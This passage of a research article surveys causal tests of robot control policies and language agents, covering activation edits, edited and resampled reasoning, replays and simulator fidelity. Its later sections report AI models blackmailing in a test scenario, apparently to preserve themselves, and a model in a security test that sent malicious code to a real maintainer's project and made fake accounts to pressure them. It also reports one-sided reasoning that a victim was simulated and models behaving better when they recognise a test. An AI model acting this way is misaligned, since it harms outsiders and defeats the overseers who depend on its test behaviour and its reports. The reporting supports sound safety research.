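Suppose the target range is 20 to 25 cm and the probe reads 12 cm in one state and 19 cm in another. A fixed edit that adds 8 cm brings the first reading to 20 cm but raises the second to 27 cm, which is too high. No fixed edit can bring both into the range, because the readings are 7 cm apart and the range is only 5 cm wide. The adjusted edit adds 8 cm to the first and 1 cm to the second, so both reach 20 cm. Buurmeijer and colleagues found the same problem with a fixed edit in π0.5, where it moved the average reading into the target range but left some individual readings outside it.

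In a rollout, a fixed edit can also overshoot, because it continues at full strength even as the arm rises and the policy needs less of a push. An edit that depends on the current reading stops when the reading is in range.

But the formula guarantees only the probe's reading. If later layers don't use that direction, the reading will be as intended but the arm will move as before. The probe may also become less accurate during steering, because Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted it to rollouts of the unedited policy, and the edited policy can reach states absent from those rollouts.

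### What the adjusted edits achieved

They therefore ran π0.5 in closed loop, with 100 rollouts for the simulated grasping test and 50 per method for each physical test. The table gives the share of rollouts with the preferred outcome. The adjusted edits added about 1% to computing time.

| Preferred outcome | No edit | Changed instruction | Value vectors | Adjusted edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grip a wine bottle by its base (simulated) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
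| Grip a mug of coffee by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana over a metal fork for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl over a plastic one for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

General damage to the policy is a poor explanation, because the arm still gripped the mug or the chosen object. For the blender and the oven, however, handling the chosen object counted as success, and the researchers didn't test whether the robot could finish the job.

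In another simulated test, the arm had to keep its lift below 10 cm or raise an object at least 20 cm. The adjusted edits greatly increased the share of rollouts that met each requirement, and task success stayed high. Value vectors kept the lift below 10 cm in about 74% of rollouts but never raised the object at least 20 cm. This resembles the UR5 result, where only "low" worked.

Directly limiting the arm's commands also worked well, although the 20 cm requirement needed an extra 4 cm margin. There is therefore little need to edit activations for a simple height limit. Editing them seems more useful for choices that are hard to express as limits on movement, such as which object to take.

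The rollouts show that these edits can control a choice, but they don't fully establish what the directions represent. A probe that separates rollouts ending at the banana from those ending at the fork could use the object's identity or any other difference between the two groups, such as the direction the arm moved. Swapping the banana and the fork after fitting the probe would help distinguish these explanations. The comparison lacks another useful control, a random direction of the same size.

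It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from adjusting the strength, because the adjusted edits use a different direction from the value vectors. A fairer test would use the probe's direction for both methods and compare a fixed strength with an adjusted one over full episodes.

Another way to test a direction's label is to reverse the edit. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this in closed loop with directions for approaching a particular mug, where a positive edit encourages the approach and a negative edit suppresses it. A general disturbance could also keep the arm away from a mug, but it would be much less likely to make the arm approach that mug when the sign changes. The paper presents its experiments mainly as a proof of concept, and finding a representation that suits both probing and steering remains an open problem.

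## Language agents: fixed histories, regenerated runs and replays

A language agent's history is text, which makes it easier to experiment on than a robot's. A researcher can change one message in a recorded conversation and either keep the rest word for word or let the agent regenerate everything after that message. A researcher can also restart a long task halfway through with altered notes about what has happened so far. These methods can lead to very different conclusions about the same model.

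### Messages in repeated games

Lorè and colleagues had pairs of language models play four simple games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent chose A or B, and the payoffs depended on both choices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each agent earns more by choosing B whatever the other does, but both earn more if both choose A than if both choose B. In half of the games, the agents exchanged one short, non-binding message before each choice. The study covered four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and six framings, such as business rivals or friends, with 100 pairs for each combination.

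Without messages, the model Granite changed its move from one round to the next 91.7% of the time, and with messages the rate was 73.5 percentage points lower. An agent that picks A with a fixed probability *p* in each round switches at a rate of 2*p*(1−*p*), which is at most 50%, so this kind of random choice can't explain Granite's rate without messages. 83.2% of its agents switched in every round.

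To find out how much the latest message contributes, the researchers went back to recorded games with messages. They kept the history fixed, deleted only the message the agent had just received, and read off its probability of choosing A. If $p_t$ is that probability in round *t*, the chance that independent choices in two neighboring rounds differ is

$$E_t=(p_t-p_{t+1})^2+v_t+v_{t+1},\qquad v_t=p_t(1-p_t)$$

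The squared term measures *drift*, the change in the agent's preference between the two rounds. The other two terms measure *uncertainty* about the choice within each round.

An agent that picks A with 90% probability in both rounds has an $E_t$ of 0.18, all of it from uncertainty. If the probability falls from 100% in the first round to 0% in the second, $E_t$ is 1, all of it from drift.

| Model | Reduction in switching over whole games | Reduction from the latest message, history fixed |
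|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 83.2 points | 12.9 points |
| Granite 3.3 | 73.5 points | −0.8 points |
| Gemma 2 | 14.5 points | −0.4 points |
| Falcon 3 | 8.3 points | 4.4 points |

For Granite, the latest message had almost no effect on average (95% interval −1.54 to 0.00). It made each choice more certain but increased the drift in probabilities between rounds, and the two effects cancelled out. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the large effect over whole games comes from earlier messages, the agent's own messages or the accumulated interaction.

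The recordings may explain part of the gap. They come from games with messages, so when the researchers deleted one message, the earlier ones were still in the text. Play had often already settled by then, so there was probably little switching left to prevent. Running whole games in which the messages stop after the first round would show whether early messages are enough.

Granite does react to the text in that position. When the researchers replaced the partner's message with irrelevant sentences such as "The sky is blue", its expected switching rose by 10.9 points compared with no message. In another test, they varied both the partner's last move and the message. Compared with a cooperative message, a selfish one raised expected switching by 19.9 points when the partner had just played A and lowered it by 12.7 points when the partner had just played B. Large effects in opposite directions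 can therefore average to nearly zero.

### Removing a direction while the agents play

For Qwen and Falcon, the researchers also edited activations during new games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They averaged a layer's activations after cooperative messages and after selfish ones, balancing the partner's last move, and scaled the difference between the two averages to length 1. This gave a direction *d*. Whenever an agent chose a move, they removed that direction from the activations *h* at the last token:

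$$h'=h-(h^{\top}d)\,d$$

The agents wrote their messages without any edit. For each layer, the researchers compared 60 edited games with 60 unedited ones that had the same framing and random seed.

At layer 22 of Qwen, switching rose from 6.0% to 70.0%, but the agents had not started choosing at random. In each round, Qwen strongly favored one move, though often a different one from the round before. The average entropy of its choices was 0.125 nats, about the same as for an agent that gives one move a 97% probability. A coin flip has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Someone who checked only the confidence of single decisions would have missed the change.

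The researchers also measured a one-step effect by adding the direction to recorded prompts and checking how much the preference for A over B moved, minus the same figure for a random direction. It was a poor guide to what happened in whole games:

| Layer | Qwen, one-step effect | Qwen, change in switching | Falcon, one-step effect | Falcon, change in switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.099 | +1.6 points | 0.030 | −5.0 points |
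| 20 | 0.098 | +9.9 points | 0.035 | +58.1 points |
| 22 | 0.209 | +64.0 points | 0.028 | +52.0 points |
| 24 | 0.162 | +36.5 points | 0.025 | +13.3 points |
| 26 | 0.130 | −3.4 points | 0.023 | +30.6 points |

Qwen's layer 26 had a larger one-step effect than layer 20, but removing the direction at layer 26 didn't increase switching. This may be partly because adding a direction and removing it are different edits.

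The whole-game test has no random control, so it can't show that this direction is special. Removing a random direction would be too weak a control, because activations with thousands of dimensions have almost no component along a random direction. A fairer control would subtract a random vector the same size as the component that the real edit removes.

It's also unclear what the direction represents. A cooperative message recommends A as well as expressing goodwill, so the direction might simply mean "play A". Alternatively, the edit might cancel the influence of the messages. Without messages, Qwen switches 85.2% of the time in this game, so a rise to 70.0% could be a partial return to its default. That explanation fits Falcon less well. Falcon switches 52.3% of the time without messages, but removing the direction at layer 20 raised its switching by 58.1 points, to at least 58.1%, so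 the edit seems to do more than cancel the messages.

### A readable quantity that gives little control

Many language agents write out long reasoning before each action, and researchers can also edit that text as a history. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small maze drawn in text. At each step, it receives the current maze but no record of its earlier moves, so the only history behind a move is the reasoning for that move.

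The *belief-action gap* measures how badly an action fits the information that seems to be available inside the model. Probes turn the activations into a probability distribution *q* over possible states of the maze. A second model, fitted to the agent's own choices, gives each state a value *g*. If *T*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows action *a*, the gap is

$$R=\max_{a'}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

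Suppose that going up has the highest expected value, 3.95, but the agent goes right, which has an expected value of 2.47. The gap is then 1.48.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced an answer before any reasoning, and 0.268 after reasoning. But the probes' accuracy at finding the agent's exact location fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made actions more consistent with the model's information without improving its estimate of the state.

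The size of that drop is uncertain. The value model predicted only 29.2% of new actions before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. A value model that fits the agent's choices better tends to produce a smaller gap, so better fit could explain part of the drop. The probes also read only the last three tokens of the reasoning, but the model can still look up its location in the maze, which remains in the prompt.

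Three decisions show the problem more directly. In each, the agent walked into a wall, although it correctly answered that the way was blocked when the researchers asked separately. The agent also rarely changed its mind as a result of correcting a fact. The researchers cut the reasoning at many points, forced an answer at each, and recorded when the preferred move changed. Only 14 of the 682 changes coincided with a change in the correctness of any of the model's answers about the maze.

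The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. A readout from the activations of the last 12 tokens could predict how decided the model was, with a rank correlation of 0.77. (A predictor that used only the length of the reasoning reached 0.64, so much of this is simply progress through the text.) Okcu and colleagues then edited those same activations to push the model towards a chosen move:

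| Edit | Share of cases in which the model switched to the chosen move |
|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with the move | 3.6% |
| Add a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Copy a small part of the activations from a decision that favored the move | 0% |
| Copy all the activations of the 12-token window | 20.8% |

Editing the text worked much better. The researchers combined the maze from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. On average, the model gave the move from the transplanted reasoning a probability of 60–67%, and the move from the original decision only 13–17%. Adding one sentence claiming that the second-choice move was correct usually changed the answer. It always did when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, and it did 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence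 changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

This contrast isn't a fair comparison of text with activations. The readout measures *how decided* the model is, while the edits try to change *which* move it chooses, and there is no reason to expect information about the first to give control over the second. The edits also cover very different amounts of history. The reasoning for a typical decision is about 1,480 tokens long. An activation edit changed at most 12 of those tokens, so the model could still draw on the rest, whereas a transplant replaced all the reasoning.

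The full copy of the window changed the move in 25.0% of cases and produced the intended move in 20.8%, so most of the changes were to the intended move. This is hard to explain as general damage, which would spread the changes over the other moves.

All these results concern only the agent's next move, which the researchers forced by stopping its reasoning and demanding an answer. They didn't let the agent continue through the maze, so the study can't show whether any of the edits would make it fail to reach the goal. One wrong step in a maze is often easy to undo. The added sentence also came immediately before the forced answer, so the model had no chance to reconsider it.

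### Regenerating the reasoning after one sentence

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, let the model continue after an edit. They argue that one reasoning trace is a poor basis for causal claims, since it's only one of many that the model could have written from the same prompt. Their main example is a scenario in which a model can blackmail someone over an affair, apparently to preserve itself. They collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. To estimate the effect of a sentence, they used *resampling*:

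1. Cut the trace just before the sentence.
2. Let the model write 100 new continuations from that point, each ending in a final response.
3. Keep the continuations in which the new sentence means something different from the original.
4. Compare their outcomes with the outcomes when the original sentence stays in place.

The method extends earlier work by some of the same researchers, *Thought Anchors*. If $S_i$ is the original sentence and $T_i$ its replacement, the importance of the sentence is

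$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\big]$$

where *A* is the outcome with the original sentence, *A′* is the outcome after resampling, and $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from", judged by a model that compares sentences. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart.

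After losing a sentence, a model often writes the same idea again a few lines later, much as a robot with feedback corrects its own path. The outcome then barely changes, even if the idea matters. Macar and colleagues therefore count how many times they have to intervene before an idea stops reappearing, and call this count the idea's *resilience*. A stricter measure of importance uses only continuations in which the idea never returns.

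By the simple measure, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. By the stricter one, sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing a threat to expose the affair, had the clearest effect on the outcome. Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, usually disappearing for good after one to four attempts, and had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two possible outcomes, a change in the blackmail rate from 60% to 63% would give a value of about 0.002.

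So a sentence like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" probably doesn't drive the decision, and Macar and colleagues suggest that such sentences are closer to rationalizations. But this result covers only written sentences, because the prompt stays the same in every continuation. The model could still represent a threat to itself without writing about it. Removing the threat from the prompt, or suppressing a representation of it, would test that possibility.

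Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other traces changed the blackmail rate very little. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. A handwritten sentence often reads as out of place, and the model continues as if it were absent or soon writes something that overrides it.

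This seems to contradict Okcu and colleagues, whose handwritten sentence changed the chosen move in most cases. The difference in design could explain the conflict, since Okcu and colleagues forced an answer straight after the sentence, while Macar and colleagues let the model continue. The models and tasks also differ, so only a direct comparison would settle the matter. An easy way to run one would be to add the sentence in the maze, let the model finish its reasoning, and count how often it still chooses the new move.

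Resampling can also trace an influence that the model never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked, and one trace for each question that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first few sentences of each trace into a prompt with no hint, generated 100 continuations, and repeated this with longer and longer portions of the trace.

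Copying part of a trace is much like activation patching, but with text in place of activations. The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the trace was copied. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence accounted for most of it. The hint seems to have slightly influenced many small steps, including decisions about whether to double-check. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often with the hint.

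These experiments cover a single response. When an agent uses tools, a new continuation may contain a command that was not in the original run, so researchers need a way to supply its result. They can restart the real environment from a saved state or have another model make up a plausible result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used the second method when it investigated an incident from its own testing.

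### Replaying an incident with different facts

In July 2026, AISI tested the hacking skills of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organizations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

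Mythos 5 had referred to these people as "personas", so it may have attacked because it thought they were simulated characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the researchers did not yet know to what extent the agent had believed this. If this belief caused the attack, telling the model that the maintainer is real should stop it.

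Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by changing the agent's notes. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary, because the full text would no longer fit. The replay used that step:

1. Take the original run at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and produce the summary.
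2. Replace misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones.
3. Add up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer is a real person with no connection to the test, and that the internet is real.
4. Let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator that has no internet access supplying the results of its commands.
5. Separately, give the model the same summary and ask whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it is within scope.

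They ran 25 continuations at each of nine edit counts, from 0 to 16. With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But in every run, even with all 16 edits, it still prepared, attempted or completed an attack.

When the researchers also added a section to the summary that said "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs. They find it worrying that the number wasn't zero. The result is also a useful control because it shows that the summary can change what the model does, so Mythos 5 didn't continue despite the facts about the victim simply because it ignored the summary.

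This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, in which a mistaken belief leads to the attack and correcting the belief stops it. The belief may still play a role, because the model's answers changed during the runs with 16 edits. The researchers asked about the maintainer after each turn, and Mythos 5 answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. Its answer at the start of a replay may therefore differ from the one it would give just before it attacks.

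Järviniemi and colleagues interpret this drift as *motivated reasoning*, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all of them for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model tested. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers have such a file.

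That one-sidedness is fairly good evidence of bias, but the evidence for its cause is weaker. The researchers suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks, but say they don't have enough information about the training to check. They also rely heavily on what the models write, which they can't verify independently. The replays edited the text and not the activations, so they can't show which internal representation keeps the attack going.

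The mismatch between answers and actions wasn't unique to Mythos 5. Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The other six often continued it in situations where they said it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

A replay of one incident can't show how common the behavior is, so Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 simulated hacking challenges, each offering a chance to attack an outsider. In 60% of runs, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

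| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Some models with low figures might attack more often if it were easier. When GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 held back, their reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because most of its runs reached the limit on text length before the limit on turns.

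### Suppressing awareness of a test

Mythos 5.1 attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but it isn't clear why. It may respect the limits of a task better, or it may be more likely to recognize a test of its conduct and behave better because of it. Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in such a test in only 2% of runs, and Anthropic's newer models mentioned this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues measured this awareness but didn't change it, and they say they can't tell how much of the improvement it explains.

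Intervening on the model's internals could help separate the two explanations. A researcher would look for a direction in the activations that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, suppress it at every step, and rerun the whole scenario. If the model misbehaves more with the direction suppressed, its good conduct may have depended partly on recognizing the test.

The edit could also have damaged the model's judgment in general. Comparing it with a random edit of the same size would help check for this, and so would measuring whether the agent still does the legitimate part of its task as well as before.

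If the model's behavior doesn't change, the researcher needs evidence that the suppression worked. The edit might stop the model from writing about a test without stopping it from recognizing one, so counting how often its reasoning mentions a test isn't enough. The clues are still in the prompt, and the model may represent them in more than one direction. A better check would use pairs of scenarios that differ only in how obviously they are tests. If the unedited model behaves differently across each pair and the edited model doesn't, the edit has probably removed the awareness that affects its behavior.

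## Whether the simulator can be trusted

Most of the robot rollouts described so far took place in simulation. If researchers train a policy on LIBERO's demonstrations and test an edit to it in LIBERO, the rollouts correctly show what the edit does there. They may not show what the same edit would do on a physical robot, because the simulated physics and images are only approximations.

### How modeling errors add up

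A simulator can be slightly wrong at every step and badly wrong about the whole episode. The *simulation lemma* relates the two. Let *P* be the real dynamics, which give the probability of each next state after an action, and let $\hat P$ be the simulator's version. For a policy π and an episode of *T* steps,

$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{(s_t,a_t)\sim d^{\,t}_{\pi}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)}\hat V_{t+1}(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)}\hat V_{t+1}(s')\Big]$$

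Here $\hat J$ is the success rate in the simulator, *J* is the success rate in reality, and $d^{\,t}_{\pi}$ is the distribution of states and actions that the policy reaches at step *t* in reality. $\hat V_{t+1}(s')$ is the chance of success if the rest of the episode runs in the simulator from state $s'$. The proof uses hybrid runs like those in the performance difference lemma, but the dynamics change partway through instead of the policy.

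Suppose the simulator never misjudges the probability of any set of next states by more than ε. Since $\hat V$ lies between 0 and 1, each term in the sum is at most ε, and so

$$\big|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|\le T\varepsilon$$

If ε is 0.05% and there are 300 steps, the bound is 15 percentage points, so when the simulated success rate is 70%, the real one could be anywhere from 55% to 85%. For a quantity that can grow by 1 at every step, such as the number of steps the arm spends off its path, the bound is $\varepsilon T(T-1)/2$, or about 22 steps.

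This bound is not very informative for a deterministic physics engine. If the engine always puts the hand 0.1 mm from its true position, ε is 100%. The exact formula is more useful because it weights each error by how much the error changes the chance of success. By this measure, simulators are least reliable when the robot touches things. An error of 0.1 mm hardly matters while the hand moves through empty space, but it could decide whether the fingers grip the rim of a bowl or slip off it.

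### Measuring fidelity

Researchers can rarely measure ε for a real workspace, so they run several policies both in simulation and on the robot and compare the success rates. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation *r*, which is 1 if the success rates, plotted with one point per policy, fall exactly on a rising straight line.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out two weaknesses of *r*. It penalizes a simulator that ranks every policy correctly if the points lie on a curve. And if the policies perform about equally well in reality, a little noise can change *r* drastically. They therefore also report the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV):

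$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf 1\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

where $R_i$ and $S_i$ are the real and simulated success rates of policy *i*, and the indicator $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 when the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order. Each policy's score is the largest real difference that the simulator got the wrong way round, and MMRV is the average of these scores. Here is an invented example with four policies and two simulators:

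| Policy | Real success | Simulator X | Worst violation, X | Simulator Y | Worst violation, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 0 | 35% | 0.25 |
| B | 60% | 30% | 0.05 | 50% | 0.20 |
| C | 55% | 35% | 0.05 | 45% | 0.25 |
| D | 20% | 10% | 0 | 10% | 0 |

Simulator X swaps B and C, whose real success rates differ by only 5 points, so its MMRV is just 0.025. Simulator Y ranks the best policy third, and its MMRV is 0.175. The correlation is 0.98 for Simulator X and 0.71 for Simulator Y. Simulator X has excellent scores on both measures even though its success rates are 22.5 points too low on average, so neither measure shows that a simulator's absolute success rates are right.

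### From SIMPLER to scenes rebuilt from video

In 2024, Li and colleagues used these measures to test SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common robot setups. They tuned the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until it reproduced recorded motions, pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, and matched the textures of the objects and the arm. Across six policies and three types of task, simulated success had an average correlation of 0.924 with real success, while action error on held-out demonstrations had an average correlation of only 0.308. The six policies included one from the very start of training, and such a wide range of ability makes a high correlation easier to get.

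Visual details mattered a lot. One policy never succeeded with the simulator's original arm colors but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the tuned versions. Matching only some of the textures did not improve the ranking, perhaps because the scene then looked inconsistent.

SIMPLER's pasted backgrounds work only for fixed cameras, which excludes most current VLAs because they also use a wrist camera. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) solves this by rebuilding the whole scene in 3D from a two-to-five-minute video. It represents the scene as many small colored disks, which a computer can draw from any angle, and extracts solid surfaces for the physics engine. Across six real environments, the correlation between simulated and real performance averaged 0.9 and never fell below 0.81.

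After training on LIBERO's demonstrations, nearly all the policies succeeded on LIBERO 90–95% of the time, but their performance on real robots ranged from poor to good. LIBERO scores therefore did little to predict real performance. This is a warning for interpretability research, which relies heavily on LIBERO, because two policies with the same score may work quite differently inside.

PolaRiS, however, ranks policies reliably only after researchers briefly train each one on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. This training changes the network's weights, so a feature found beforehand may behave differently afterwards. A researcher could avoid this problem by finding the feature in the retrained network and running that same network on the real robot.

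A more recent method needs no such retraining. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *ReVeal*, ran identical trained policies on a humanoid robot and in reconstructions of its workspace. They compared three ways of reconstructing the background from the same video, using three VLAs, eight tasks and 50 episodes per condition:

| Reconstruction method | Correlation with real success | MMRV | Average error in success rate |
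|---|---|---|---|
| 2DGS | 0.773 | 0.235 | 24.6 points |
| PGSR | 0.850 | 0.205 | 15.2 points |
| PGSR-D | 0.960 | 0.102 | 5.0 points |

The simulated objects and robot were the same in all three versions, so errors in the background alone can apparently distort success rates by 20 points or more. Image similarity measured by DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, was a better guide to this distortion than a pixel-by-pixel comparison. The 5-point error is impressive, but the researchers had trained every policy on 200 to 300 demonstrations of the task it was tested on and placed objects only where the demonstrations had. An edited policy may stray further from the situations in its training data.

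### Video models as simulators

World models like those in RolloutFaith can also replace a physics engine by generating the camera images that a policy receives. They don't need models of individual objects, and in principle they can handle cloth and liquids, which are hard to simulate by other means.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared predictions from the video generator Veo 2, which the researchers had trained further on robot data, with more than 1,600 real trials. The predictions ranked eight versions of a robot policy accurately on ordinary tasks. The researchers then edited the starting images to change the background, add distracting objects or replace the object to pick up, and set up matching real scenes. For one policy, predicted and real success across these changes correlated at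 0.86.

The simulator also predicted specific failures by the robot. In one generated video, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it, and the real robot did the same when the researchers recreated the scene with props. But the predicted success rates were too low overall, each episode lasted only eight seconds, and new objects sometimes appeared when the gripper touched something.

*PlayWorld* (2026) trained a video model on recordings of a robot playing on its own. The model's predictions correlated with real success at 0.877 across policies with widely differing success rates, based on 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy.

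The most detailed test of such models is less encouraging. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran five policies in seven world models and compared the results with those from RoboTwin, an ordinary physics simulator used as the reference. The best world model's success rates had a correlation of 0.597 with the reference, but its correlation for the stage of the task at which each policy failed was only 0.052. Rerunning RoboTwin gave correlations of 0.942 and 0.903 on the same two measures, so chance differences between runs can't explain the gap.

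The researchers also looked for small changes to a scene that sharply lowered a policy's success rate, such as turning a bottle by 20 degrees. In one case, success fell from 100% to 0% in the reference, but four world models predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of just 20 points. Across 60 such changes to scenes, the models underestimated the effect in 95.2% of comparisons. The researchers had deliberately chosen changes with large effects, which left more room for underestimates than for overestimates. But the models also often got the direction of the effect wrong, and even the best model for each type of change was right in only 59% to 76% of cases.

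### Edited policies reach different states

The studies above validated their simulators on ordinary trained policies. Editing activations produces a policy that nobody trained, and the simulator needs to be accurate for that policy. The simulation lemma averages the simulator's errors over $d^{\,t}_{\pi}$, the states that policy $\pi$ reaches. For an edited policy $\pi_I$, the average is over $d^{\,t}_{\pi_I}$ instead, so a simulator that is accurate for the trained policy can be inaccurate for the edited one.

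Edits send robots into unusual states. In Swann and colleagues' experiments, amplifying one feature made the arm run into a basket and push it aside. How far a real basket would slide depends on friction and weight, which simulator designers often leave at default values. An ordinary policy rarely pushes the basket, so a wrong friction value would hardly affect its success rate, and the usual validation would miss the error.

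Learned world models also tend to show robots succeeding, because that is what most of their training videos show. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen et al., 2026) defines *optimism bias* as the rate at which a model shows success after actions that should fail, such as opening the gripper too early, and reports it in many kinds of models. This bias could easily ruin an ablation study. If zeroing a feature makes the gripper miss the cup, but the world model shows the cup rising anyway, the researcher will conclude that the policy doesn't need the feature.

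*DreamTrue* (Li, Li et al., 2026) provides the closest available test of unusual actions. It shifted the end point of recorded arm movements and had world models generate videos of the altered movements. People then judged whether the contact between robot and objects looked physically possible. In four existing models, 7.5% to 54.4% of the videos contained an impossible interaction. The paper's own model started at 48.1% and fell to 6.3% after further training that penalized such defects. However, a video can look possible and still show the wrong outcome, and there were no real recordings of the altered movements to compare with.

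Grant and colleagues ran edited policies in four simulated benchmarks, including SIMPLER's environments, and repeated one kind of injection on a physical UR10e arm. The physical test used a separately trained policy and different tasks, so it doesn't measure how well any of these simulators predicts the effect of an edit.

A researcher could test the simulator directly by treating each edit as a separate policy. They would run perhaps ten edits of different strengths, including random ones, both in simulation and on the robot, then calculate *r* and MMRV across the edits. If the simulator ranks the edits by their real effects, that is some reason to trust it for similar edits. The test would require hundreds of physical rollouts, but later experiments on the same robot could reuse the result.

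### What an imperfect simulator can still support

Comparisons between edited and unedited runs are usually safer than absolute success rates. If the simulator changes the unedited policy's success rate by $b_0$ and the edited policy's by $b_I$, then

$$\hat\Delta=\Delta+(b_I-b_0)$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the simulated effect of the edit and Δ is the real one. Suppose an edit lowers real success from 80% to 50%. If poor lighting in the simulator costs both policies 20 points, the simulated rates are 60% and 30%, and the effect is still 30 points. But if the edited policy knocks objects over and the simulator is too forgiving about this, the simulated rates might be 60% and 45%, and half the effect disappears. In the worst case, the two biases have opposite signs, and the error in the effect can reach 2*T*ε, twice the bound for a single success rate.

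Results from SIMPLER suggest that biases often cancel in a physics simulator. When Li and colleagues varied the weight of a can and the friction of the gripper and a drawer, success rates changed by up to 15%, but their correlation with real success stayed high. SIMPLER also predicted how much new table surfaces would lower success. Plain colors lowered it by 4% on the real robot and 2% in simulation, and patterned surfaces lowered it by 25% and 24%. These tests changed the scene and not the network, so they are only indirect evidence about edits to the network.

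Researchers can fairly safely trust a good physics simulator on the direction of a large effect, particularly if the outcome occurs before the arm touches anything. For example, which of two objects the arm moves towards depends mainly on the images and the arm's own motion, and researchers can check both. But whether the arm holds on to a slippery object, how hard it presses and how it handles cloth all depend on the physics that is hardest to simulate. For learned world models, the WorldFailBench results suggest that researchers need to check even the direction of a large effect on a real robot or in a physics simulator.

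Comparing the tested edit with a random edit of the same size also helps here. If the simulator exaggerates the harm from any disturbance, it will probably exaggerate the harm from both edits, so the comparison removes part of the error.

Success rates near 0% or 100% hide effects, however good the simulator is otherwise. If visual flaws reduce a policy's success rate to 5% in simulation, no ablation can lower that rate by more than 5 percentage points.

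Simulator faults are more likely to mislead a researcher who searches for the strongest effect. According to the survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a policy optimized inside a world model may exploit the model's mistakes. A researcher who screens hundreds of features in a simulator and keeps the one with the largest effect runs a similar risk, because a simulator fault may have produced that effect. Repeating the test in a second simulator with a different physics engine would catch some of these cases.

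### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

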